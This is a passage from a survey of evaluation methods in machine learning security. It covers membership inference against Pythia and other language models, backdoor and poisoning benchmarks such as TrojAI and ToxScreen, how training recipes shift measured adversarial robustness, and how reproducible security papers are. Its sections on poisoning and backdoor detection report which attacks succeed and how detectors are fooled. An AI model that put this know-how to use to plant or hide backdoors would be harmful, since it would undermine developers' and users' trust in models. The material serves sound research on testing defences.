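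Publishing a blind baseline next to each attack helps, but it does not settle whether the attack detects real leakage. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports such a baseline for Pythia. On GitHub code, the blind method had an AUC of 0.79 and the new attack 0.85, so most of the attack's apparent success could be achieved without the model. Yet at a 1% false-positive rate, the blind method found no members, while the attack found more than half. The attack could be detecting real leakage, or it could be using a difference between members and non-members that the blind method was too crude to detect.

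### Stronger attacks and a cleaner split

The near-chance results on Pythia could mean that language models leak little about membership, or that the attacks might be weak. LiRA, a strong attack, could help decide between these explanations, but it requires training many language models to serve as shadow models.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they took a pool of up to 100 million web texts and trained every model on a random half, so any given text was in the training data of some models but not others.

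LiRA, run with 128 shadow models, achieved AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699 against target models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data for their size. The AUC was highest for the 85-million-parameter model and lowest for the 489-million-parameter model, so larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

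Weak attacks therefore seem to have caused at least part of the earlier failure, although Hayes and colleagues used different models and data from Duan and colleagues. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve, but the results don't limit how much a model could leak, since someone may invent a better attack than LiRA.

The attacks did not classify individual texts consistently. LiRA's chance of correctly recognising a given training text had an average standard deviation of 0.143 across training runs, and for many texts it was close to one half, so a different random seed could reverse the result. Another team could replicate the overall AUC and still disagree about which texts were members, which matters a great deal if the attack is meant as evidence that a developer trained on a particular document.

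Wang and colleagues later found a way to get a clean split from some public models. The developers of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families, released their training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. For each checkpoint, texts used before it was saved are members, and texts used later are non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so both groups come from the same distribution. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on the resulting Pythia test.

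Wang and colleagues tested six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. They lacked the resources to run an attack like LiRA, so their result is compatible with the modest leakage that Hayes and colleagues found.

This method weakens the objection to a public-models rule only for models with unusually complete records. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of the widely used Llama and Qwen families do not publish the records it requires.

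### Models known to be clean or poisoned

Testing backdoor detection requires a similar game. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a version in which the tester trains one model on poisoned data and one on clean data, then flips a coin to decide which to give the detector, along with a few correctly labelled examples. The tester must train both models in order to measure both missed backdoors and false alarms.

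The tester also needs to control how the backdoor is trained into the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. When training was either more or less intense than usual, one detector's accuracy on a text dataset fell from 100% to 0%, which presumably means that it missed every backdoored model. This experiment would not have been possible with downloaded models, even if a few of them had contained backdoors.

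Even with purpose-trained models, "clean" and "poisoned" are not perfectly distinct categories. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes detectors that kept flagging classifiers that were merely inaccurate. The test team responded by making its models as accurate as it reasonably could, and as resistant as possible to adversarial examples, which can look just like backdoors. The false alarms continued, and the teams building detectors had to add filters for them.

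Poisoning may also have side effects that reveal a model has been poisoned. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering the triggers of poisoned language models, reports that some of its models behaved very differently on tests of truthfulness, and that models became broadly easier to jailbreak. A detector could learn to spot this general damage and then fail on a more careful attack that avoids it. WikiMIA has a similar problem, because its labels were correct but could be guessed from dates.

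### Defences that act during training

Some defences change how a model is trained. A defender might filter suspicious examples out of the data, remove duplicates, or add noise so that no single record has much influence. A researcher can measure how well a model trained this way resists attack by testing a public one, but measuring the defence's contribution requires a second model trained identically except for the defence.

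Developers occasionally publish two versions of a model that differ in their training data. One version of Pythia was trained on the full Pile and the other on a copy with duplicates removed, and Duan and colleagues found that membership inference attacks did worse on the second. But Wang and colleagues point out that removing duplicates from only the training portion gives it a different distribution from the test portion, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing duplicates.

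In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a family of language models for comparisons of this kind. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and two versions of the data. One version is ordinary web text. The other also contains planted book passages, biographies and test questions, each appearing between 0 and 256 times. They assigned the number of copies at random, so the texts with zero copies serve as proper non-members.

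Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the planted texts less, even with the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues trained six further models with the texts planted at different stages of training, and found that a model can forget sensitive text that appears only early in training. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early. Hayes and colleagues independently found that texts from late in training were easier to identify, which supports placing sensitive data early.

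Defences against poisoning take more compute to test than defences against attacks on a finished classifier. An attacker who knows how a filter works will choose different poisoned data, and each new choice means training the model again, whereas an adaptive attack on a finished classifier needs no retraining.

### Purpose-trained models as shared test sets

As a compromise, one group can train models for a particular security question and publish them so that others can test on the same weights. ToxScreen and Hubble both do this. Such models would satisfy a rule that requires only public targets, but not one that requires models people already use. *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers a collection of models and common implementations of 20 attacks and 32 defences. For image classifiers and other models of the pre-chatbot era, the largest effort was TrojAI, whose test team trained 19,264 models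 and planted backdoors in about half of them.

Sharing trained models saves a lot of computing. According to the TrojAI report, a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 GPU. At that rate, training 1,000 models would take one GPU 7 to 14 months. Some detectors also need labelled models before they can work. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), one experiment used 90 clean and 90 poisoned models for training and another 50 for testing.

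Shared sets also establish which models are poisoned, but they cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. BackdoorBench reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across 5 poisoning rates, 4 model types and 4 datasets. Testing every attack against every defence in all of these settings would take 51,200 pairings, so it covered less than a quarter of them. For one TrojAI round, the test team estimated that its settings could produce about 900 million models, and analysed around 300.

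Sets of language models tend to be much smaller. One TrojAI round had 12 models for training detectors and 12 for testing them. A detector that guessed at random would get at least 9 of the 12 test models right about 7% of the time.

Detectors become tuned to these sets. The TrojAI report states that detectors often overfitted the models their developers had trained them on, so its analysis of what makes a backdoor hard to find excludes those models. Tuning can also be built into a method. ULP, a detector that learns from example models, assumes that the backdoors in the test models use the same trigger as those in the training models, but a real attacker has no reason to use that trigger.

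How a set of models is made can also make detection easier. In early TrojAI rounds, the test team trained each image classifier from a different random start. In later rounds, it added backdoors to already trained models, which changed the weights very little. According to the report, this simplified the task in some ways, especially for detectors that inspect weights. A high score in the later rounds may therefore be weak evidence that a detector would work on a model whose original weights the defender has never seen.

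TrojAI's main protection was to keep its test models hidden, so that teams could not inspect them by hand. Teams received a public training set and submitted software, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models. NIST limited how often each team could submit, and official entries had to be able to retrain on a new set of similar models.

Teams tuned their detectors to the score even though the models were hidden. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and so encouraged teams to build detectors that gave probabilities close to 50%. The organisers switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

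Keeping purpose-trained models hidden also does not make them resemble the models people use. TrojAI's largest language models had 9 billion parameters. Hubble's longest training runs used 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, a commercial family from 2024. Duan and colleagues found that membership attacks improved with model size and generally weakened as training data grew, so it is hard to predict whether a result from Hubble would be stronger or weaker at Llama 3's scale.

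## How training choices change measured robustness

When researchers train their own target models, their choice of training recipe can affect the results of a defence evaluation as much as the defence does. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from attacked inputs instead of ordinary ones.

### Adversarial training step by step

For each batch of training images, an attack first looks for a small change to every image that makes the model's loss (its penalty for bad predictions) as large as possible. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images, keeping their original labels. Because the weights have moved, the next batch needs new attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as

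$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change to image *x*, and ℓ for the loss, while ε is the limit on pixel changes as before. Nobody can usually solve the inner maximum exactly, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random change and repeats the step

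$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)$$

Each step of the attack moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss, then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Rice and colleagues' standard setup used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for training by about ten.

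Papers on adversarial training normally name the network and the limit on how much the attack can change each input. Many other choices are easy to leave out, such as the learning rate and when it drops, the batch size, the optimiser, the stopping point, and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). The attack used during training also has settings, including its starting point.

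### Inconsistent recipes

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used 30 to 300 passes over the data, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three values of weight decay. They then trained the same large network, WRN-34-10, with each of these values and tested it with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

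| Weight decay | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Accuracy under PGD varied by more than 7 points, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A team that tuned its model only for accuracy on ordinary images would have had no reason to notice this variation.

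Other settings also had large effects. On a smaller network, switching from standard gradient descent with momentum to the Adam optimiser cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points, but Pang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by raising the learning rate in proportion. Some details, such as gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training, made little difference.

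### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained models can become less robust on new data as training continues, whereas models in ordinary deep learning often keep improving, or at least do not get much worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, so they called the problem robust overfitting. It also appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

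The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means keeping an earlier copy of the model. TRADES, a well-known method that penalises differences between predictions on original and attacked images, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with early stopping, using the same architecture and a PGD attack with the same number of steps. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms.

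Picking the best copy of the network by its score on the test images makes the result slightly too optimistic. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, the stopping point was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images. Robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the copy that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set therefore explains little of the gain from early stopping.

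Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code already used early stopping. It also used a weight decay of 0.0002, whereas Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain PGD training. In the comparison that seemed to show how much early stopping helps, plain PGD training therefore also had a better weight decay.

### Separating the method from the recipe

Suppose a new defence has a robust accuracy of 53.0% and its baseline has 50.0%. The authors report a gain of 3 points, but they trained the new defence with a newer recipe. To find out where the gain came from, they need to train both methods with both recipes. These numbers are invented:

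| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| New defence | 50.5% | 53.0% |

The method adds 0.5 points under either recipe (down each column), while switching to the new recipe adds 2.5 points with or without the method (across each row). Anyone who used the new recipe would therefore have got most of the reported gain without the method.

The method's effect can also depend on the training recipe. If the new defence had scored 48.0% with the old recipe, it would be 2 points worse than the baseline with that recipe and half a point better with the new one. An average of the two effects would not show that the defence helps only with the new recipe.

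Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with plain PGD training and with TRADES, using two values of weight decay and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. They reported accuracy under AutoAttack.

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES beats plain PGD training by 2.2 points when both use the worse weight decay and by 1.6 points when both use the better one. Weight decay has a larger effect, with the better setting adding 3.5 points to plain PGD training and 2.9 to TRADES. If only plain PGD training gets the better setting, as in Rice and colleagues' comparison, it beats TRADES by 1.25 points. TRADES therefore seems to have a real advantage, and the claim that early stopping accounted for nearly all recent progress was too strong. However, the table gives only one figure for each combination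 of method and weight decay, and doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

A two-by-two comparison covers only two training recipes, and it may be that neither suits the baseline. Tuning each method separately with the same effort, using images kept apart from the test set, is fairer.

### Why one training run is not enough

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so repeating it with another random seed gives a different model. If the standard deviation between seeds is *s* and each of the four cells contains *n* runs, the standard error of the method's average effect is

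$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Robust accuracy varies little between runs in some published experiments. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points across five runs. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.7 points across three runs. Five runs per cell would be more than enough to detect the half-point effect in the invented example if the standard deviation were 0.15 points, but at 0.7 points the standard error would still be 0.31 points and the effect could easily be noise.

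Repeating an experiment with more seeds can also strengthen a claim. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method with four baselines on a task scored in degrees of error. The method's average worst-case error was 27 degrees with both five and fifteen seeds, but the p-value for the least favourable comparison fell from 0.15, too high to rule out chance, to 0.002.

Certified robustness, the share of inputs with a proof of robustness, may vary far more across training seeds than ordinary accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points. Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that claimed improvements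 of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness, and none gave confidence intervals.

Those 11 improvements may still be real. The 28.9 figure comes from the limit on pixel changes at which the networks differed most, and Le and Cao tested only 100 images. They also used ordinary training, and the spread may be much smaller for networks trained to be easy to certify. Even so, the result is a good reason to ask for several seeds, especially as picking the best seed does not reliably help. In a second experiment, on images of the surface of Mars, networks that did well on one half of the test set often did not do well on the other half.

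### Recipes, data and scale in recent work

Some of the earlier advice from Rice, Pang and their colleagues depends on the amount of training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that robust overfitting nearly disappeared when CIFAR-10 models trained on 20 million additional generated images. The best model came at the end of training, so early stopping gained little. Extra data had also helped Rice and colleagues, whose best small network reached 59.8% with 500,000 additional images, compared with 53.3% without them.

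Recent gains from new algorithms are often smaller than these effects. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method with the previous best on the same small network. Under AutoAttack, its best checkpoint scored 51.00% and the older method's scored 50.72%, while the final checkpoints were almost equal. *AdaGAT* (2025) claims a larger improvement, from about 52.2% to 53.6%, but trained the earlier methods with the settings from their original papers. This is faithful to the original work, but it reintroduces the differences in training settings that Pang and colleagues had warned about five years earlier.

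Comparisons across many published models are also hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the ordinary accuracy of robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of normally trained models. It repeats the comparison without reference models pre-trained on huge outside datasets, which is fairer to robust models trained only on the standard images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2% lower for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4% lower for each tenfold increase in model size. They concluded that data quality, architecture and training objective mattered more than scale. These figures are associations, so they may not show the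 effect of enlarging a dataset alone.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* offers a better-controlled comparison. It covers 1,440 combinations of pre-trained network, loss, fine-tuning method and dataset, each with its own tuned settings. TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training, which supports the view that its advantage is real, but the two were about equal on attention-based networks. Longer training raised the best average accuracy over ordinary, corrupted and attacked images from about 41% after 5 passes over the data to about 66% after 50.

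Training length also changed which models ranked highest. After 5 passes, the top three had all started from adversarially pre-trained networks, but after 50, the best model of that kind was ninth. A paper that tested only one length could recommend the wrong starting network for anyone training for a different length of time. Even in this comparison, slower networks got fewer tuning trials because every network got the same amount of computing.

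Default settings may also fail on new data. *SORA* (2026) reports that the settings of one fast adversarial training method, N-FGSM, did not carry over well between datasets. Two others, ZeroGrad and GradAlign, failed on a set of medical images with every setting tried, so better tuning would probably not have helped. The paper promotes a rival method, but its comparison is more convincing because it includes a grid search over the competing methods' settings.

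The best learning rate can depend on the attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attackers who cannot see the target model's weights. They found that lower learning rates improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks that transfer from another model, while higher ones improved it by up to 28% against attacks that repeatedly query the target. The likely reason is that a high learning rate produces a smoother model, which is harder to fool through small trial-and-error changes but more closely resembles the attacker's own model. Researchers who test a defence against only one of these attacks could therefore mistake the effect of a different learning rate for a general improvement.

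Training choices also affect the measured robustness of language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarially training spam classifiers, built from Pythia models of different sizes, to bring the success rate of GCG below 10%. GCG is an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for text to add to the input. Larger models reached the target with less adversarial training relative to their original training compute, with the share falling from about 0.3% to 0.03% as model size increased. When the training used a weaker attack that picks tokens at random, no model of any size reached the target, so scale helped models reach it only when they were trained against the stronger attack.

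Training recipes, data and scale therefore still explain a good deal of the reported progress. None of these studies measures how much each contributed to the overall improvement since 2018, and the TRADES results show that better algorithms also contributed.

### Poisoning attacks under one setup

The victim's training recipe matters even more for poisoning, because the attack must still work after the model is trained. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created tests of four well-known attacks. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope try to make a model misclassify one chosen image. The Clean-Label and Hidden-Trigger Backdoors target any image that carries a patch. In setups close to the original papers, the four attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time.

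Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one part of each setup at a time. The original tests of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope used models trained with Adam and without data augmentation (random flipping and cropping of the training images). With standard gradient descent and augmentation, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. The Hidden-Trigger Backdoor's success rate dropped from 69% to as low as 18% when a ResNet-18 replaced the older AlexNet-style network.

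Some original tests also made attacks unusually easy. Three of the attacks supposedly used transfer learning, in which a model trained on one dataset is adapted to another, but the two datasets overlapped. The original Feature Collision experiments mostly used a single pair of classes, frogs and aeroplanes, and success rates depended heavily on the pair. Feature Collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped, so it would work poorly for hiding a real object that a camera might see from several angles.

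To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark with random targets, a limit of 8/255 on changes to the poisoned images, and fixed training settings. It included two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. These are the CIFAR-10 success rates:

| Attack | Setup close to the original | Fine-tuned, network known to attacker | Fine-tuned, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
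|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

The older attacks were less dangerous in ordinary conditions than they had seemed. But poisoning remained a threat, since Bullseye Polytope worked very well when the attacker knew the network, and Witches' Brew worked on about a quarter of targets even when the model was trained from scratch. The low figures are also only for particular attacks, and an attacker who knew the victim's training recipe might design a better one.

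An attack's success rate can vary even when studies use the same benchmark code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used code from the same benchmark to test gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, as the benchmark did, but got a different average success rate, 78.9%. The gap could be because they attacked only aeroplane images, trained for 40 passes instead of 200, and always used the network that the attacker knew, whereas the benchmark averages over three networks.

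The average attack success rate of 78.9% combines easy and hard targets. Of 900 combinations of image and intended wrong label, 58.7% succeeded in all eight training runs, while 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The usefulness of the average therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose an easy target.

Later experiments have found similar sensitivity elsewhere. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares 36 pairs of language models fine-tuned on the same poisoned data with two learning rates. The attack reached its 60% success threshold in 16 of the models trained at the higher rate and in none at the lower. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of learning rate, although half the pairs may also have differed in their random seed. All the models came from one family.

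In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a malicious participant can try to add a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that the honest participants' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began in the published test of A3FL, a strong attack. When they re-ran the test with a constant rate, the backdoor's accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, and the backdoor faded up to 79% sooner. The constant rate also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%, but a more careful choice of settings shortened the backdoor's life by 98.6% while reducing ordinary accuracy by only 2.9 points.

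Researchers also need to report how many poisoned examples they used. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the dataset size, and success rates did not consistently rise or fall. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that for language models the absolute number matters more than the percentage. In one experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned batches at different points in training, though results were noisier when the learning rate was high.

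The performance of backdoor defences also varies with the dataset. In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and re-tested a selection on three datasets and four architectures. Several defences did well on handwritten digits or CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet only one, Metasift, stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. The others either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

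### The cost of rebuilding a pipeline

A two-by-two comparison with five seeds per cell takes 20 training runs. If adversarial training takes ten times as much compute as ordinary training, these runs are equivalent to about 200 ordinary runs, before any tuning. Poisoning tests also take a lot of compute, because every trial requires training the victim model again. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most tests but only 25 when training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset. At 25 trials, a measured success rate of 44% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

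Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 runs. They chose only defences with working public code, so they did not have to reconstruct any method from its description. About 80% of the papers they reviewed had released code.

Released weights save much of this work for anyone checking a finished defence. Attacking those weights is also the right test for someone deciding whether to use the model, because they don't need to know whether its robustness came from the algorithm or the training recipe.

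Released weights alone can mislead readers who are choosing between training algorithms. Pang and colleagues warned that ranking released models can undervalue good methods that were run with poor settings, as the TRADES comparison shows. A released model also comes from a single random seed, which may have given the best result of several. For poisoning, a released model can show that an attack worked once, but measuring the attack's success rate on newly trained models requires the data and the training code.

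Model weights are much more useful together with the training settings that produced them. Rice and colleagues obtained adversarially trained ImageNet models from another team and continued training them with the same settings. Robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, which showed that the published result depended on when the original team had stopped training.

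## Whether published code and models can be run again

Rice and colleagues could continue another team's training because they had its weights and settings. Most machine learning papers at security conferences come with much less, and much of the released code no longer runs.

### How many results other people can reproduce

Olszewski and colleagues examined 744 papers published between 2013 and 2022 at four leading security conferences: CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. They included any paper whose system involved training a machine learning model, so their figures cover security tools that use machine learning, such as phishing detectors and password guessers, as well as attacks on models and defences of them.

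The researchers searched for code in the papers, through search engines and on authors' websites, and found it for 298 papers (40%). They then followed the instructions for each artefact and compared its output with the paper. In the table, "incomplete" means that the code ran but lacked parameters, files or usable output.

| Conference | Papers | With code | Did not run | Same results | Different results | Incomplete |
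|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 744 | 298 | 166 | 59 | 11 | 66 |

So 56% of the artefacts did not run and 20% gave the claimed results. As a share of all papers, that is 59 out of 744, or 7.9%. (The outcomes add up to one more than the number of artefacts at every conference, so the counts may be slightly off.)

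Of the 70 artefacts that ran and produced a comparable number, 59 produced one that matched the published one. The main obstacles to reproduction were missing and broken code. The most common fault was that authors had not recorded which versions of other software they used, and some of those versions were no longer available. Other artefacts lacked files or instructions. In one, the main program was commented out, and another printed only the word "DONE!".

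Only 17% of the artefacts, or about 51, included a trained model, which is roughly 7% of all the papers. For the rest, anyone who wants to attack the original model has to train a copy, often without knowing all of the original's settings. Only 312 papers fully described these settings, such as the number of layers, and 267 did not describe them at all.

### How the limits affect the count

Olszewski and colleagues spent at most one hour setting up or debugging each artefact. This limit probably had the largest effect, because 166 artefacts never ran. If more time had got half of these working, and they had given the claimed results as often as the artefacts that did run (43%), the team would have reproduced the results of about 95 papers, or 13%.

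They also stopped training after ten hours, although some models needed months. A partly trained model usually scores worse than the published one, so the time limit alone may explain why some results differed. But only 11 artefacts gave different results, and if longer training had fixed all of them, the total would have been 70 papers, or 9.4%.

A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Some tolerance is necessary, but 5% is wide for comparing defences. If a defence had a published robust accuracy of 53% and the baseline had 50%, a new result of 50.4% would count as a reproduction, even though nearly all of the improvement would have disappeared.

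Olszewski and colleagues recorded the most favourable outcome for each artefact, which also raises the count of successes. Some of the code was up to ten years old, so code that failed their tests may have worked when its paper came out.

A result can be correct even if its code does not run. Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers from their descriptions and succeeded for 62%. That sample is too different from theirs for a direct comparison, but some methods can clearly be rebuilt without the original code.

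### Artefact evaluation committees

Many security conferences now have committees that test the artefacts of accepted papers and award badges. The usual badges certify that an artefact is available online, works, or reproduces the paper's results. The applied security conferences ACSAC and WiSec set up committees in 2017, followed by USENIX Security in 2020 and CCS in 2023.

Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020. The difference had a p-value of 0.068, and they concluded that committees had not significantly increased the availability of code. The test is weak evidence either way, because only one of the four conferences had a committee during those years, and a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05 is not evidence that committees have no effect. Even a clear increase could have come from a general trend towards releasing code.

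They also re-tested 19 artefacts that the USENIX Security committee had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with its badges for 15. Most disagreements arose because only the committee had access to some data, or because software packages had since changed.

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 2,009 papers on all kinds of security, published at ACSAC, WiSec, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P between 2013 and 2023. Artefacts existed for 579 papers (29%), and about 35% of these ran. Only 78 papers (3.9%) had an artefact that ran and was meant to reproduce the paper's results, even though the team now allowed a 10% difference. Among the 324 machine learning papers, 36% had artefacts and 39% of those ran, slightly below the 40% and 44% in the earlier study.

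Between 2013 and 2023, the share of papers at these four conferences that came with code rose from 3% to 50%, and the share with code that ran rose from about 1% to 21%.

At ACSAC, artefacts that went through the evaluation committee were more likely to run than those that did not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so there was no clear difference. Olszewski and colleagues suggest that the venues' results differ because their procedures do. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month reporting problems to authors, who can fix them and try again, whereas WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and announce the outcome.

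The evidence that repeated fixing helps is weak, though the idea is plausible. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and submitting an artefact is voluntary, so authors whose code already works are probably more willing to do it.

Badges are also an imperfect guide to what outsiders can run. Of the artefacts certified as reproducing their paper's results, about two thirds ran, a tenth needed special hardware or software, and a quarter did not run. One paper had all three badges although its public artefact produced only supplementary figures. But some artefacts with only the "functional" badge reproduced the published results.

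*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that committees do not usually check whether an artefact is safe to run. Olszewski and colleagues found an artefact that switched off a standard memory protection on the user's computer, did not switch it back on, and did not mention this in its instructions.

### What the conferences require

The four leading conferences have different rules, and USENIX Security's are the strictest. For its 2026 conference, it required authors to share their artefacts when they submitted a paper, or to explain in an "Open Science" appendix why they could not. Acceptance depended on the artefacts staying public, and under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX could reject even conditionally accepted papers that did not comply. A committee checked that artefacts were available, but testing whether they worked and reproduced the results was optional.

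The *Submission instructions* also required authors to use a permanent archive such as Zenodo and not rely on GitHub or a personal website. This could prevent many artefacts from being lost. In the 2023 study, 95% of artefacts were on GitHub, and the 2025 study found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years.

For 2027, USENIX has kept the appendix and encourages authors to release artefacts, including models, that reviewers need to evaluate a paper's main contributions. This is close to asking for weights, but researchers proposing a defence could argue that their training code is enough. Neither the 2026 call nor the 2027 call asks for tests on public models. The 2026 call required papers on the security of machine learning to state a threat model, including how general and practical the attack is. It also invited replication papers, which USENIX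 no longer accepts as a separate category for 2027.

IEEE S&P "strongly encouraged" authors to share artefacts from accepted 2026 papers and let them choose which badges to seek. NDSS made artefact submission optional for 2026. It listed models among the things authors could include, but the process did not require anyone to release weights. The 2026 CCS paper template has an Open Science appendix.

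*Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* argues that artefact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artefacts, but has not yet led researchers to build on each other's work.

### Reasons for withholding artefacts

USENIX accepts several reasons for not publishing an artefact, including licences, non-disclosure agreements, the risk of misuse, and harm to the people a study involved. Of the 269 papers in the 2023 study whose authors did not make their data available, 243 did not explain why.

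Many researchers who publish attacks and defences would have no good reason to withhold their models. A small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, contains no private records and is of little use to a criminal. Researchers who train such models on public benchmarks can usually release the weights without harming anyone.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold an attack than to withhold a defence. Working code for an attack on a commercial product could help criminals before the company has fixed the weakness, but researchers can often release the code after the fix. A defence is supposed to withstand attackers who know how it works, so keeping it secret mainly prevents other researchers from designing adaptive attacks against it.

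Privacy can be a reason to withhold weights as well as data. Strong membership inference attacks can identify some of the people in a training set from the model alone, so a model trained on medical records may be unsafe to publish. Researchers could release a version trained on public records instead, but it might have different weaknesses.

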